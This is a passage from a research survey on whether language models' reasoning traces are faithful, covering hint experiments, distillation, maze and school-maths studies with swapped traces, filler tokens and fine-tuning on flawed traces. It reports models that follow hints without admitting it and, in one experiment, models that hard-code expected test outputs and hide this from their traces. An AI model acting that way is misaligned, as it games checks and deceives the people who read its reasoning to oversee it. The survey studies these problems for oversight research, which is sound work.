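A reasoning trace can be faithful in two ways, which these tests measure separately. It has *causal faithfulness* if the answer depends on it, and *explanatory faithfulness* if it describes the real reasons for the answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found some traces with only the first property and others with only the second.

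They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X", with X chosen at random. They then looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. They also measured the probability the model gave its final answer after each step of the trace.

In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1, the probability of the hinted answer often rose during the trace even though the trace did not acknowledge the hint. The trace helped move the model to its answer but left out a main reason for it, so it had causal faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness. In QwQ-32B, the probability was already high before the trace began and barely changed. Some of those traces credited the hint, which was a real reason for the answer, but the answer did not depend on the trace.

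These traces resembled accurate post hoc rationales, although they came before the answer. Getting the same answer with and without a trace therefore does not show that the trace is a false account. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) supports this point. In its experiments, answers stayed the same mostly when the model started with a strong belief, while unfaithful traces were more common when the belief was weak.

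*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested newer models, giving 12 openly available reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. Young cites earlier tests by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Some of the improvement may come from differences in how researchers score the traces. Three methods of scoring the same 10,276 cases in Young's data gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

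Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answer texts that followed. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their output. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of what is in a long trace. Either way, readers who see only the answer text will usually not learn about the hint, and checking that text for correctness will not reveal it.

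A distilled model can rely on its trace without disclosing what influenced its answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models changed their initial answer after writing a trace in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for the other models they tested. But on graduate-level science questions, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports that a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model acknowledged influential hints 54.3% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

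Whether faithfulness improves with size also depends on the test, so developers cannot assume that scale will fix the problem. Across 62 models, Siegel and colleagues found that larger models did better on their word-insertion test. They measured whether explanations mentioned inserted words more often when those words changed the answer, so that an explanation could not score well simply by repeating the whole question. But Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found no advantage for larger models before special training.

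### A teacher's trace in a student's training

Suppose a teacher model adds 36 and 59 by writing out the digits and carries, and uses what it wrote to reach 95. Its trace is faithful in both senses. A student trained on many such traces may learn to write the same lines while getting the sum from something like the lookup table described earlier. The lines would then not describe how the student got its answer, even though they described how the teacher did.

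Conversely, a teacher's unfaithful traces could help produce a student whose own traces are faithful. A large teacher may get 95 without using the carries it writes down, while a small student that cannot add in one step has to use them. So checking the teacher's traces is not enough to tell whether the student's will be faithful.

Student models copy the style of the traces they are trained on. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on traces from the larger model Kimi K3. Before training, Qwen3-8B abandoned a line of reasoning and tried another 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. After training, the rate was 0.27, close to the 0.23 in Kimi K3's traces. Kimi K3 may have backtracked so rarely because it was given the answer, the recorded product, but its instructions also asked for concise, structured text. Qwen3-8B isn't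 given the answer when it solves a new problem, so its direct style is poor evidence that it found the solution directly.

Some evidence suggests that student models learn more than style from their teachers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compares which sentences in 128 traces received the most attention (internal weight) from a teacher model and a student model. The two models agreed more after the student trained on the teacher's traces. But two models can attend to the same sentence and use it differently.

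Not everything in a student's trace comes from the teacher. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the trained student give to each sentence. Some sentences come mainly from the teacher, some come mainly from the student, and others were already likely in both the teacher and the original student.

Other researchers do not try to preserve the teacher's reasoning. In *TraceForge* (2026), a generator keeps the teacher's answer fixed and writes a new trace for it in the style of the student's model family. The stated aim is to produce a useful training example, not to reconstruct the teacher's hidden reasoning. Such a trace could faithfully record how the teacher reached its answer only by luck, but the faithfulness of the student's later traces would still need to be tested separately.

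### Training for faithfulness and its price

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to train a student model to write faithful reasoning traces. A teacher model saw the right answer to each question and wrote a rationale for it. It also wrote rationales for wrong answers. The researchers then trained a student with 3 billion parameters to give whichever answer the supplied rationale supported, with a label marking the deliberately wrong cases. This meant the student could not do well in training by answering from the question alone.

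Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by how much a student model's rationale helped another model predict the student's answer. On StrategyQA, the yes/no dataset that Kawabata and Sugawara also used, the rationale improved prediction by 19.4 points after ordinary distillation and by 29.4 points with the full method, while the student's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 60.8%. On the other three datasets, faithfulness rose by about 4 to 7 points, and accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +0.2 points.

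Students trained on rationales written by people were the most accurate on all four datasets, but their faithfulness score on StrategyQA was only 3.4. This fits the point that training on good rationales doesn't necessarily make a student's own rationales faithful. However, a rationale that reveals the answer in its last line will score well on this measure even if the student never used the rationale.

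Hase and Potts apply a related idea to larger models. They remove a hint from the question, record the model's new answer and check whether another model can predict that answer from the original trace. If it cannot, the first model rewrites its trace to state the hint's influence, and training favours the version that makes the prediction possible. The method improved detection of hint-driven answers by about 35 points. It improved prediction by only 2 points on more general changes to the question, and the gains did not carry over to hints that argue against an answer. A model can also pass this test while still following hints, as long as its trace states their influence.

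*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes ways to change how a model learns from its reward in reinforcement learning without changing the reward itself. In the most successful version, only the trace's tokens contribute directly to parameter updates. On mathematics problems without hints, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way was as accurate as one trained normally. When the researchers later added wrong hints, both models followed them about equally often. But as training went on, the hints' influence remained visible in the first model's traces and became harder to see in those of the normally trained model.

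Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which ordinary reinforcement learning on checked answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Where researchers have measured how much accuracy is lost by preventing this, the loss has been small, but they worked with models far smaller than today's leading systems. Two of the other methods in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, which block direct connections between the question and the answer, needed too much computation for the 7-billion-parameter experiment.

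Another experiment in the same paper rewarded models for repairing code so that it passed a set of visible tests. The models learned to hard-code the expected outputs, and after ordinary training they almost never mentioned this in their traces. After the modified training they still cheated, but the cheating was visible in their traces much more often. People who read traces to find out what a model is doing need that information whether or not users accept the model's answers.

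## Models trained from scratch on correct and on mismatched traces

Premise 1 is that a model can become accurate without training on correct or readable traces. This is hard to test on large models, because their developers rarely release the training data and no program can check pages of free-form English reasoning step by step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues instead trained small models from scratch to solve mazes, using traces that a program can check line by line.

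### A search log that a program can replay

Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls. The model reads the positions of the start, goal and walls, and must write a path that moves one cell at a time. A path counts as correct if it stays on free cells and ends at the goal, even if a shorter one exists.

The traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of open cells, which it has found but not yet explored. For each one it records the number of steps from the start and an estimate of the steps left. The estimate here is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest sum of these two numbers, closes it and adds its free neighbours to the list, until it closes the goal. Valmeekam and colleagues had the algorithm print a line each time it created or closed a cell.

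Suppose the start is (1, 1), the goal is (3, 2), and the only other free cells nearby are (2, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The log would read:

```
create 1 1 c0 c3
close 1 1 c0 c3
create 2 1 c1 c2
create 1 2 c1 c2
close 2 1 c1 c2
create 3 1 c2 c1
close 3 1 c2 c1
create 3 2 c3 c0
close 3 2 c3 c0
```

The first line puts the start on the open list, with zero steps taken and an estimated three to the goal. The validator replays the log and rejects it at the first illegal operation. If the sixth line read "create 2 2 c2 c1", it would fail because (2, 2) is a wall. If the sixth line were missing, the seventh would fail because it closes a cell that would not be on the open list. The validator also rejects an error-free search if the model's final path differs from the one the search found.

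The models used the architecture of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small language model, but with a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, which reduced the parameter count to about 380 million. The parameters started from random values, so the models had no earlier training on mazes or English. Each model in the main comparison trained on 500,000 examples and was then tested on 1,000 new mazes of each of five types.

### Traces from the wrong maze

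Valmeekam and colleagues built two training sets of mazes. One uses mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, so only one route joins any two cells. The other uses Searchformer-style mazes, named after an earlier maze-solving model, which have walls placed randomly on 30–50% of the grid and may contain loops.

For each set, one model trained on correct traces. A second trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but with the traces swapped between mazes, so each trace recorded a search through an unrelated maze with a different start and goal. One more model trained on Wilson mazes and their paths without traces. The table shows the share of test mazes each model solved.

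| Training mazes | Traces in training | Wilson mazes | Random-walk caves | Searchformer-style mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer-style | Correct | 40.8% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer-style | Swapped | 45.8% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces produced no valid traces. Their traces usually failed because they began exploring from a cell other than the start or ran into a wall.

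The two Wilson models' scores, 79.9% and 83.3%, are best treated as a tie. When the researchers retrained the Searchformer-style model on correct traces, using different random starting values, its accuracy on its own kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 64.9%, a larger change than the gap between the Wilson models. The advantage of swapped traces on Searchformer-style mazes is more reliable, since the model trained on swapped traces still scored 86.8% after retraining. But the researchers did not train a model on those mazes without traces, so it is unclear how much either kind of trace helped there.

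Errors in a trace can do more damage when the answer depends on it, which is one likely reason for the advantage. Across the five test sets, 31% of the traces from the Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces contained text that the validator could not parse, compared with 4% from the swapped model. Some models also reached their 32,000-token limit without giving a path. A model that ignores the content of its trace can still answer correctly after a faulty one, as long as the trace ends.

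### Mixed traces and reinforcement learning

Models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either kind alone. In a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. Accuracy recovered only when nearly all the traces were swapped, eventually matching or passing that of the model trained on correct traces. A model trained on a mixture may be unable to tell whether the trace it has written describes the right maze, so it can neither rely on the trace nor safely ignore it.

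Valmeekam and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning on checked answers, using 10,000 further mazes. The Searchformer-style model that had trained on correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% correct on its own kind of maze. But the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Correct answers with valid traces therefore fell from about 46% of all test mazes to 39%, and all the net improvement came from correct answers with invalid traces, which rose from 11% to 50%.

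Most of the new failures involved closing a cell that was not on the open list. Reinforcement learning may have removed bookkeeping that made no difference to the path, though nobody tested this. Reinforcement learning does not always reduce trace validity. The Wilson model trained on correct traces improved from 79.9% to 89.6% on the kind of maze it was trained on, and about 98% of its correct answers then had valid traces. The corresponding swapped model reached 99.5% without ever writing a valid trace.

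### How loose the link is

In Valmeekam and colleagues' results, valid traces and correct answers were closely connected on familiar problems. When the Wilson model trained on correct traces solved a Wilson maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. They nevertheless conclude that a valid trace and a correct answer are only loosely connected.

The connection between correct answers and valid traces weakens on harder mazes. Another model was trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* logs were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of those answers had valid traces. On mazes with logs of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and only 51.8% of those answers had valid traces.

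Part of this decline occurs because a single illegal operation makes the whole trace invalid, so longer traces have more chances to fail. Each operation takes five tokens, so a trace of 4,250 tokens has about 850 operations. If errors occur independently, a validity rate of 51.8% corresponds to about one error in every 1,300 operations. At the error rate the model had on mazes of familiar length, about 78% of the longer traces would still have been valid. The rest of the decline occurred because the error rate per operation was nearly three times as high on the longer traces.

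The rule that the path must match the search is also stricter in mazes with loops. There, a model can complete a valid search and then give a different path that also reaches the goal, and the validator will reject the trace. This may be one reason the model trained on correct traces produced valid traces less often on Searchformer-style mazes than on Wilson mazes.

Valmeekam and colleagues did not edit their models' traces to see whether the paths would change, so the maze study does not show how often the traces were faithful.

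### Why unrelated text might help

Training on traces from the wrong maze raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%. These traces contain no information about the maze the model has to solve, and researchers have not established why they helped.

The extra text may help by giving the model more computation. For each token it processes, a model computes internal values called hidden states, which it can use when processing later tokens. A trace of several thousand tokens therefore lets the model do several thousand tokens' worth of extra computation on the maze, whatever the trace contains. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites evidence that a transformer trained on mazes can represent a maze's connections within the hidden state of a single token. Training a maze model on strings of dots as long as the traces would test this explanation directly, but Valmeekam and colleagues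 did not do so.

The extra text may provide computation, but the models did not consistently write more of it for harder problems. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson model wrote longer traces for mazes that took A* longer to solve, but on Searchformer-style mazes the correlation was close to zero. *Performative Thinking?* (2025), a companion paper from the same group, tested such a model on grids without obstacles. The model often produced extremely long traces and sometimes gave no solution. Extra tokens could still help even if their number doesn't match a problem's difficulty, but trace length is weak evidence of how much work the problem needed.

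Kambhampati and colleagues favour another explanation, that the model needs a consistent pattern in the training data that it can fit. This accounts well for the drop in accuracy when correct and swapped traces are mixed. It doesn't explain why the model trained on answers alone did so badly, since its training data were also consistent. They also suggest that a trace may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, though they call this idea speculative.

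The benefit could also arise during training. Varied, irrelevant text might act as *regularisation*, meaning anything in training that discourages a model from memorising its examples. The swapped traces also keep the format of a real A* log and record legal moves through real mazes. A model trained to predict them could learn which cells are neighbours and how a search spreads, even though each trace describes the wrong maze. Nobody seems to have tested these possibilities. One test would be to train a model on swapped traces and then make it answer without writing one. If it stayed accurate, the traces would have helped it learn but would not be needed when it answered.

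A smaller experiment in the maze study points towards this explanation. Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text, solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes after further training on answers alone. So a model can solve these mazes without a trace, and the small model's 10.0% score may reflect a failure to learn. However, Qwen3-8B is about twenty times as large as the small model, and its earlier training may have included maze problems.

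In that experiment, correct traces were more useful than swapped ones. On another type of loop-free maze absent from the training data, Qwen3-8B solved 78.2% when trained on answers alone, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with swapped traces. Swapped traces helped only the models trained from scratch.

### Replacing the trace with dots

Filler-token experiments test the computation explanation more directly, because they replace the trace with text that contains no reasoning, such as a row of dots. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's traces with strings of dots, some as long as the longest trace for the question, and found no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to do certain tasks as well with dots as with written reasoning. The model needed special training, and the task had to divide into parts that it could work on in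 parallel. For example, to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, a model can test many triples at the same time.

More recent large models benefit from filler without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and placed filler between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on questions of this kind and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 also improved.

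The filler dots helped only when they came after the question, as one would expect if the model uses them for computation, because a token can draw only on the text before it. Ordered number or letter sequences worked about as well as dots, but scrambled ones helped less, so even meaningless text can interfere.

Brauer and colleagues also found evidence of the computation in the hidden states. When DeepSeek V3 added two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first was detectable near the start of the filler and the second later. Their sum appeared just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually detectable but the sum was missing.

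They then copied the hidden states at the filler dots from one question into another. In questions that added a number to a single fact, the model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time. More often, the copied states only made that answer more likely. In both cases, what the model had stored at the dots affected its answer, and a reader could not have learned what that was from the dots alone.

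This makes the computation explanation for the maze results more plausible, but the gains from filler were much smaller than the jump from 10.0% to 83.3%. Filler also does not always help. A large Qwen model improved slightly on one task and not at all on the addition questions.

### When the text has to carry information

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Extra tokens alone let the model do more work in parallel, but not a longer sequence of dependent steps. To continue a computation past the last layer, the model has to write a token, which it then processes starting from the first layer. If the next step depends on an earlier result, the tokens the model writes have to carry that result.

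Theorists express this limit through a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems as the input grows, provided that the number of components does not grow too fast and some components can take majority votes. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that writes no intermediate text can solve only problems in TC⁰ (results surveyed in Kolaitis and Sengupta, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026). *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that blank tokens do not take a transformer beyond this class, even when their number grows as a polynomial in the length of the input.

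A model can solve more problems if it generates intermediate tokens and reads them back. These tokens add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If their number is polynomial in that length, one standard type of idealised transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Researchers believe that this class of problems is larger than TC⁰ but have not proved it.

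In the proofs, the transformer uses the tokens to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records one step, including the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the recorded moves, finds the last time the machine was at that position and reads the symbol it wrote then. A swapped trace would supply the wrong moves and symbols, so the simulation would fail.

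So for long chains of dependent steps, the text must carry information about the problem, though a code people can't read could record the same states. The theorems also don't show what a trained model will learn. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) adds some experimental support, reporting that transformers could learn three serial problems only when they wrote out intermediate steps.

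The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they can't be used to determine whether a particular model needs a trace for a 30 × 30 maze. A maze of that size may not need a long sequence of steps. A model could work out which cells are within two steps of each other, then within four, then eight, and ten such doublings would cover any path through the 900 cells. This takes a lot of parallel work, and thousands of irrelevant tokens might provide space for it. There is no evidence that the maze models used this method, but it shows that the maze results do not conflict with the theory. The path is also a sequence of tokens, so a maze model can do some of its step-by-step work while writing the answer.

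Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit in real models as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step such as written text. Using a related measure, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that opaque serial depth depends mostly on the number of layers and has grown slowly in openly available models. If that continues, models will still have to write out long calculations, though a different architecture could change this.

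### The same test in school mathematics

The closest thing to a published reply to the maze study is *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which supports this account. It repeated the swap with control over how many steps each problem required. The reply is not independent, since three of its six authors, including Kambhampati, also wrote the position paper. No independent attempt to replicate or rebut the maze study seems to have appeared.

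The problems come from iGSM, a generator of artificial school mathematics questions. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), each salt marsh has three more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and the task is to find the number of organs in the marsh. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23. Because the generator records which quantities depend on which, a program can check every line of a trace.

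Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer problems too. A model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
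| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |

The average accuracy of the model trained on swapped traces looks good only because most of the test problems were short. The model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but its accuracy fell to about 30% on problems with eleven. It also did slightly worse overall than the model trained without traces, so the extra tokens gave no benefit.

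Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes changed the arrangement of walls within a grid of fixed size, while the longer mathematics problems required more steps that depend on earlier ones. The form of the answer may also matter, because an iGSM answer is a single number, and a model that gets no help from its trace has to finish the calculation before it writes that number.

Partly shuffled traces still helped on these longer problems. In the version in the table, the first 30% of sentences became a single block with the same tokens in random order, and the later sentences stayed intact. The model trained on this version wrote no traces that passed the check, though they contained names and values from the right problem. At 15 operations, it was still three times as accurate as the model trained without traces. Shuffling every sentence reduced accuracy at 15 operations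 to 4.8%, probably because the model then had to write some results before the values they depended on.

The model trained only on correct traces still produced invalid traces on harder problems. At 23 operations, it answered 58.0% of problems correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces. Just over half of these invalid traces had no format or arithmetic errors and failed only when the program compared them with the problem.

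Many of the errors did not affect the answer. Of 750 invalid traces that ended in a right answer, 234 used the wrong quantity where it happened to have the right value or give the right result, and 119 contained a wrong value that the model later multiplied by zero. A person checking only the arithmetic would probably miss these mistakes, and the same substitution could give a wrong answer on a problem with different numbers.

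## Fine-tuning pretrained models on flawed reasoning

The maze and iGSM models started with random parameters, so they had to learn everything from their training examples. Most developers instead fine-tune a model that has already learned a good deal of mathematics, programming and medicine from ordinary text. Such a model may use traces mainly as demonstrations of how to work through a problem, which can be useful even when they contain errors.

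How much error a training trace can contain and still be useful depends on the kind of error. Suppose a student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. There are ten ways to add three courses to English, and one of them has no mathematics, so the answer is 9. A trace that reasons this way but gets the subtraction wrong and answers 8 is mostly sound. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) shows a trace by Google's Gemma 2 27B that reaches the correct answer by adding 3 + 3 + 3. It counts the three combinations with both mathematics courses three times and never counts the six with only one. A trace can also be useless even though every statement in it is true, because the statements are in the wrong order or belong to another problem.

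A developer who filters traces by their final answer discards the one that wrongly answers 8, but keeps the one that reaches the right answer by counting the same programmes three times. Researchers have called both kinds of trace "incorrect", and have used the same word for traces they deliberately shuffled or corrupted. A model may learn well from one of these kinds and learn nothing from another.

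### Sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning on solutions with right answers to fine-tuning on solutions with wrong ones. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote 512 solutions to each of 50 competition problems. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 50 solutions with right answers and another on 50 with wrong answers. On 256 new competition problems, the first averaged 19.3% and the second 21.2%. When the researchers took each model's most common answer from 64 attempts per problem, both scored 33.6%.

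The two-point advantage is not evidence that wrong answers help, because models that Du and colleagues trained on other sets of 50 right-answer solutions also scored between 19.3% and 21.2%. Those solutions were of similar length, but the difficulty and number of problems varied. Fifty solutions are also too few to teach much mathematics. They probably prompted Qwen2.5-32B to use a way of working it could already manage, and errors might do more harm in a larger dataset.

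Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, used several hundred times as many traces. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and a program sorted them by final answer into 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong. The researchers fine-tuned models from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on each set. Across five mathematics benchmarks, training on solutions with wrong answers produced 94.7% as much improvement as training on those with right answers.

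Yu and colleagues conclude that such training mostly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step work. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of the problems in the training set before training, 36.4% after training on right answers and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. The wrong-answer set contained no right answers to these problems, so the model had not simply memorised what it was shown. In another experiment, they trained two larger models only on problems that those models could already solve at least seven times in eight. The models improved about as much on the benchmarks as they did after training on 3,000 randomly chosen problems.

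This explanation is plausible, but the right-answer and wrong-answer sets differ in more than correctness. A problem that Qwen3-4B always solved contributed 16 traces to the right-answer set and none to the wrong-answer set, so the wrong-answer set must lean towards harder problems. It is also 16% larger. Either difference could have offset some of the harm done by errors.

No one checked the steps in either set. Chandra and colleagues checked some of their own traces by hand. Six of ten wrong-answer traces by Gemma had only minor problems, while four of ten right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. If Qwen3-4B's traces were similar, sorting them by final answer would have produced two sets that differed much less in reasoning quality than their labels suggest, and near-equal results would be unsurprising.

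Wrong-answer traces helped most when right-answer traces were scarce. With 512 right-answer traces, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% on the mathematics benchmarks, and adding five times as many wrong-answer traces raised this to 26.4%. In the maze study, by contrast, mixing correct traces with swapped ones made models worse. A wrong-answer trace is still about the right problem, so the model does not have to learn two incompatible ways of using its traces.

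Developers can also use wrong-answer traces as examples of what to avoid. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes RIFT, a method that gives right-answer traces a fixed positive reward and wrong-answer traces a fixed negative one. The method depends on the correctness of the answer being a good guide to the reasoning. If a trace's only error were in its final subtraction, RIFT would still penalise every sound step before it.

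### Why human-written solutions can do worse

Chandra and colleagues compared three sets of training traces. People wrote one set, which the researchers treat as fully correct. Gemma 2 27B wrote the other two, one with right answers and one with wrong answers, mostly to the same problems. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, after training on each set.

| Benchmark | Human-written | Gemma, wrong answers | Gemma, right answers |
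|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | none available | 16% | 36% |

Models trained on wrong-answer traces outperformed those trained on human-written traces on every benchmark that had both. This comparison does not isolate the effect of correctness, because the traces also had different authors. In the two Gemma columns, where the author is the same, right-answer traces gave better results on three of the four benchmarks, more than doubling accuracy on Countdown. A wrong answer in Countdown means that the search failed, so a model trained on such traces sees only failed searches.

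Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. The two-point gap on MATH between training on wrong answers and training on human solutions is ten problems out of 500, and Chandra and colleagues report each model's highest score during training. But the same two-point gap also appeared with Gemma-2-9B, and the gap on GSM8K is too large to dismiss as noise.

Du and colleagues found an even larger gap depending on who wrote the traces. They asked experienced competition solvers to write out their reasoning for the same 50 problems at length, then revised the results three times, first adding headings for false starts, then simple special cases, and finally rearranging the steps into the order in which someone might discover them. Fine-tuning on the four versions gave accuracies of 3.9% to 5.5%, compared with 21.2% for the wrong-answer traces from QwQ. Du and colleagues suspect that differences in style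 among the human writers partly explain the low accuracies.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that human solutions are harder for a model to learn from because they are unlike what it would write. Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, began at 0.86 on the human solutions to MATH and at about 0.57 on Gemma's. To test the idea, they had Gemma 2 27B paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. Training Gemma-2-9B on Gemma's own right-answer traces gave 34%, less than the paraphrases did. Models therefore seem to learn best from reasoning that is both correct and familiar in wording.

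But text that is easier to predict can be worse training data. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems and kept only those with correct answers. Student models trained on the DeepSeek traces reached a final loss of 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for those trained on the gpt-oss-120b traces. Yet the gpt-oss-120b students were more accurate, by about 5 points for three Qwen models and by 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

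The researchers attribute this to DeepSeek's tendency to start one alternative after another without following any of them far, which its student models learned to copy. Removing the traces with the most frequent branching raised the average score by 3.6 points. The choice between two teachers whose answers were all correct therefore mattered more than the choice between correct and incorrect answers did in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

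### Wrong steps and shuffled steps

The wrong-answer traces in these comparisons came from attempts to answer correctly. Chandra and colleagues also instructed Gemma 2 27B to write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B scored 12% on MATH before training and 23% after training on the larger model's right-answer traces alone. With a quarter of those traces replaced by flawed solutions it scored 18%, with half 14%, with three quarters 12%, and with all of them 8%, which is worse than with no training. The flawed solutions lowered the score even though their wording was no less familiar to the model than that of the right-answer traces, as the loss began at 0.59.

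In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered the content and the order of traces separately. They took 4,618 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview that reached the right answer, and trained a copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each altered version. In some versions they replaced digits at random. In others they had a language model split each trace where it checked itself or changed direction, then shuffled the pieces, deleted them or replaced them with pieces from other problems. They left the written solution after the trace intact when they rearranged the pieces. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

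| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Unaltered traces | 66.3% |
| Different traces, all with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All pieces shuffled | 56.1% |
| All pieces deleted, leaving the solution | 49.5% |
| All pieces replaced from other problems | 44.5% |

Most of the 3.2-point loss from wrong answers comes from AIME 2024, where the model solved three fewer of the 30 problems. On the two larger benchmarks, it lost 0.6 and 2.4 points.

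A model can still learn from data with 70% of the digits corrupted, despite many statements like 1 + 1 = 3, because random errors tend to cancel out. If 70% of digits are replaced by a random digit, which is occasionally the original, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time and each wrong one about 7%. A model that learns these frequencies and writes the most likely digit will still calculate correctly. When all the digits are random, every digit is equally likely and accuracy collapses. A teacher that consistently makes the same mistake would be more harmful than this experiment suggests, because its errors would not cancel out.

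Chandra and colleagues cite a related finding by Havrilla and Iyer (2024) that models tolerated many isolated miscalculations in their training data but were very sensitive to errors that carried through to all later steps.

The order of the steps mattered more than most changes to digits. Two models learned the phrases of careful reasoning without learning to connect one step to the next. After training on fully shuffled traces, one model began over 92% of its responses with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although it had not yet said anything to reconsider. The other, trained on pieces from other problems, referred to a "Case 2" without having given a Case 1.

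Replacing the pieces resembles the swap that helped the maze models, but here it left the model worse than before training. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already solve many problems by writing out its steps, so training could disrupt a useful habit that a model with random parameters doesn't have. The comparison is not exact, because each swapped maze trace was a coherent search through a single maze, whereas these traces combined pieces from many problems.

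Deleting parts of a trace does not always cause this much damage. When Li, Xi and colleagues removed random steps from gpt-oss-120b's traces, the student models became much less accurate, but removing them from DeepSeek's traces made little difference and sometimes helped. A trace with many abandoned alternatives can lose several steps and still be coherent.

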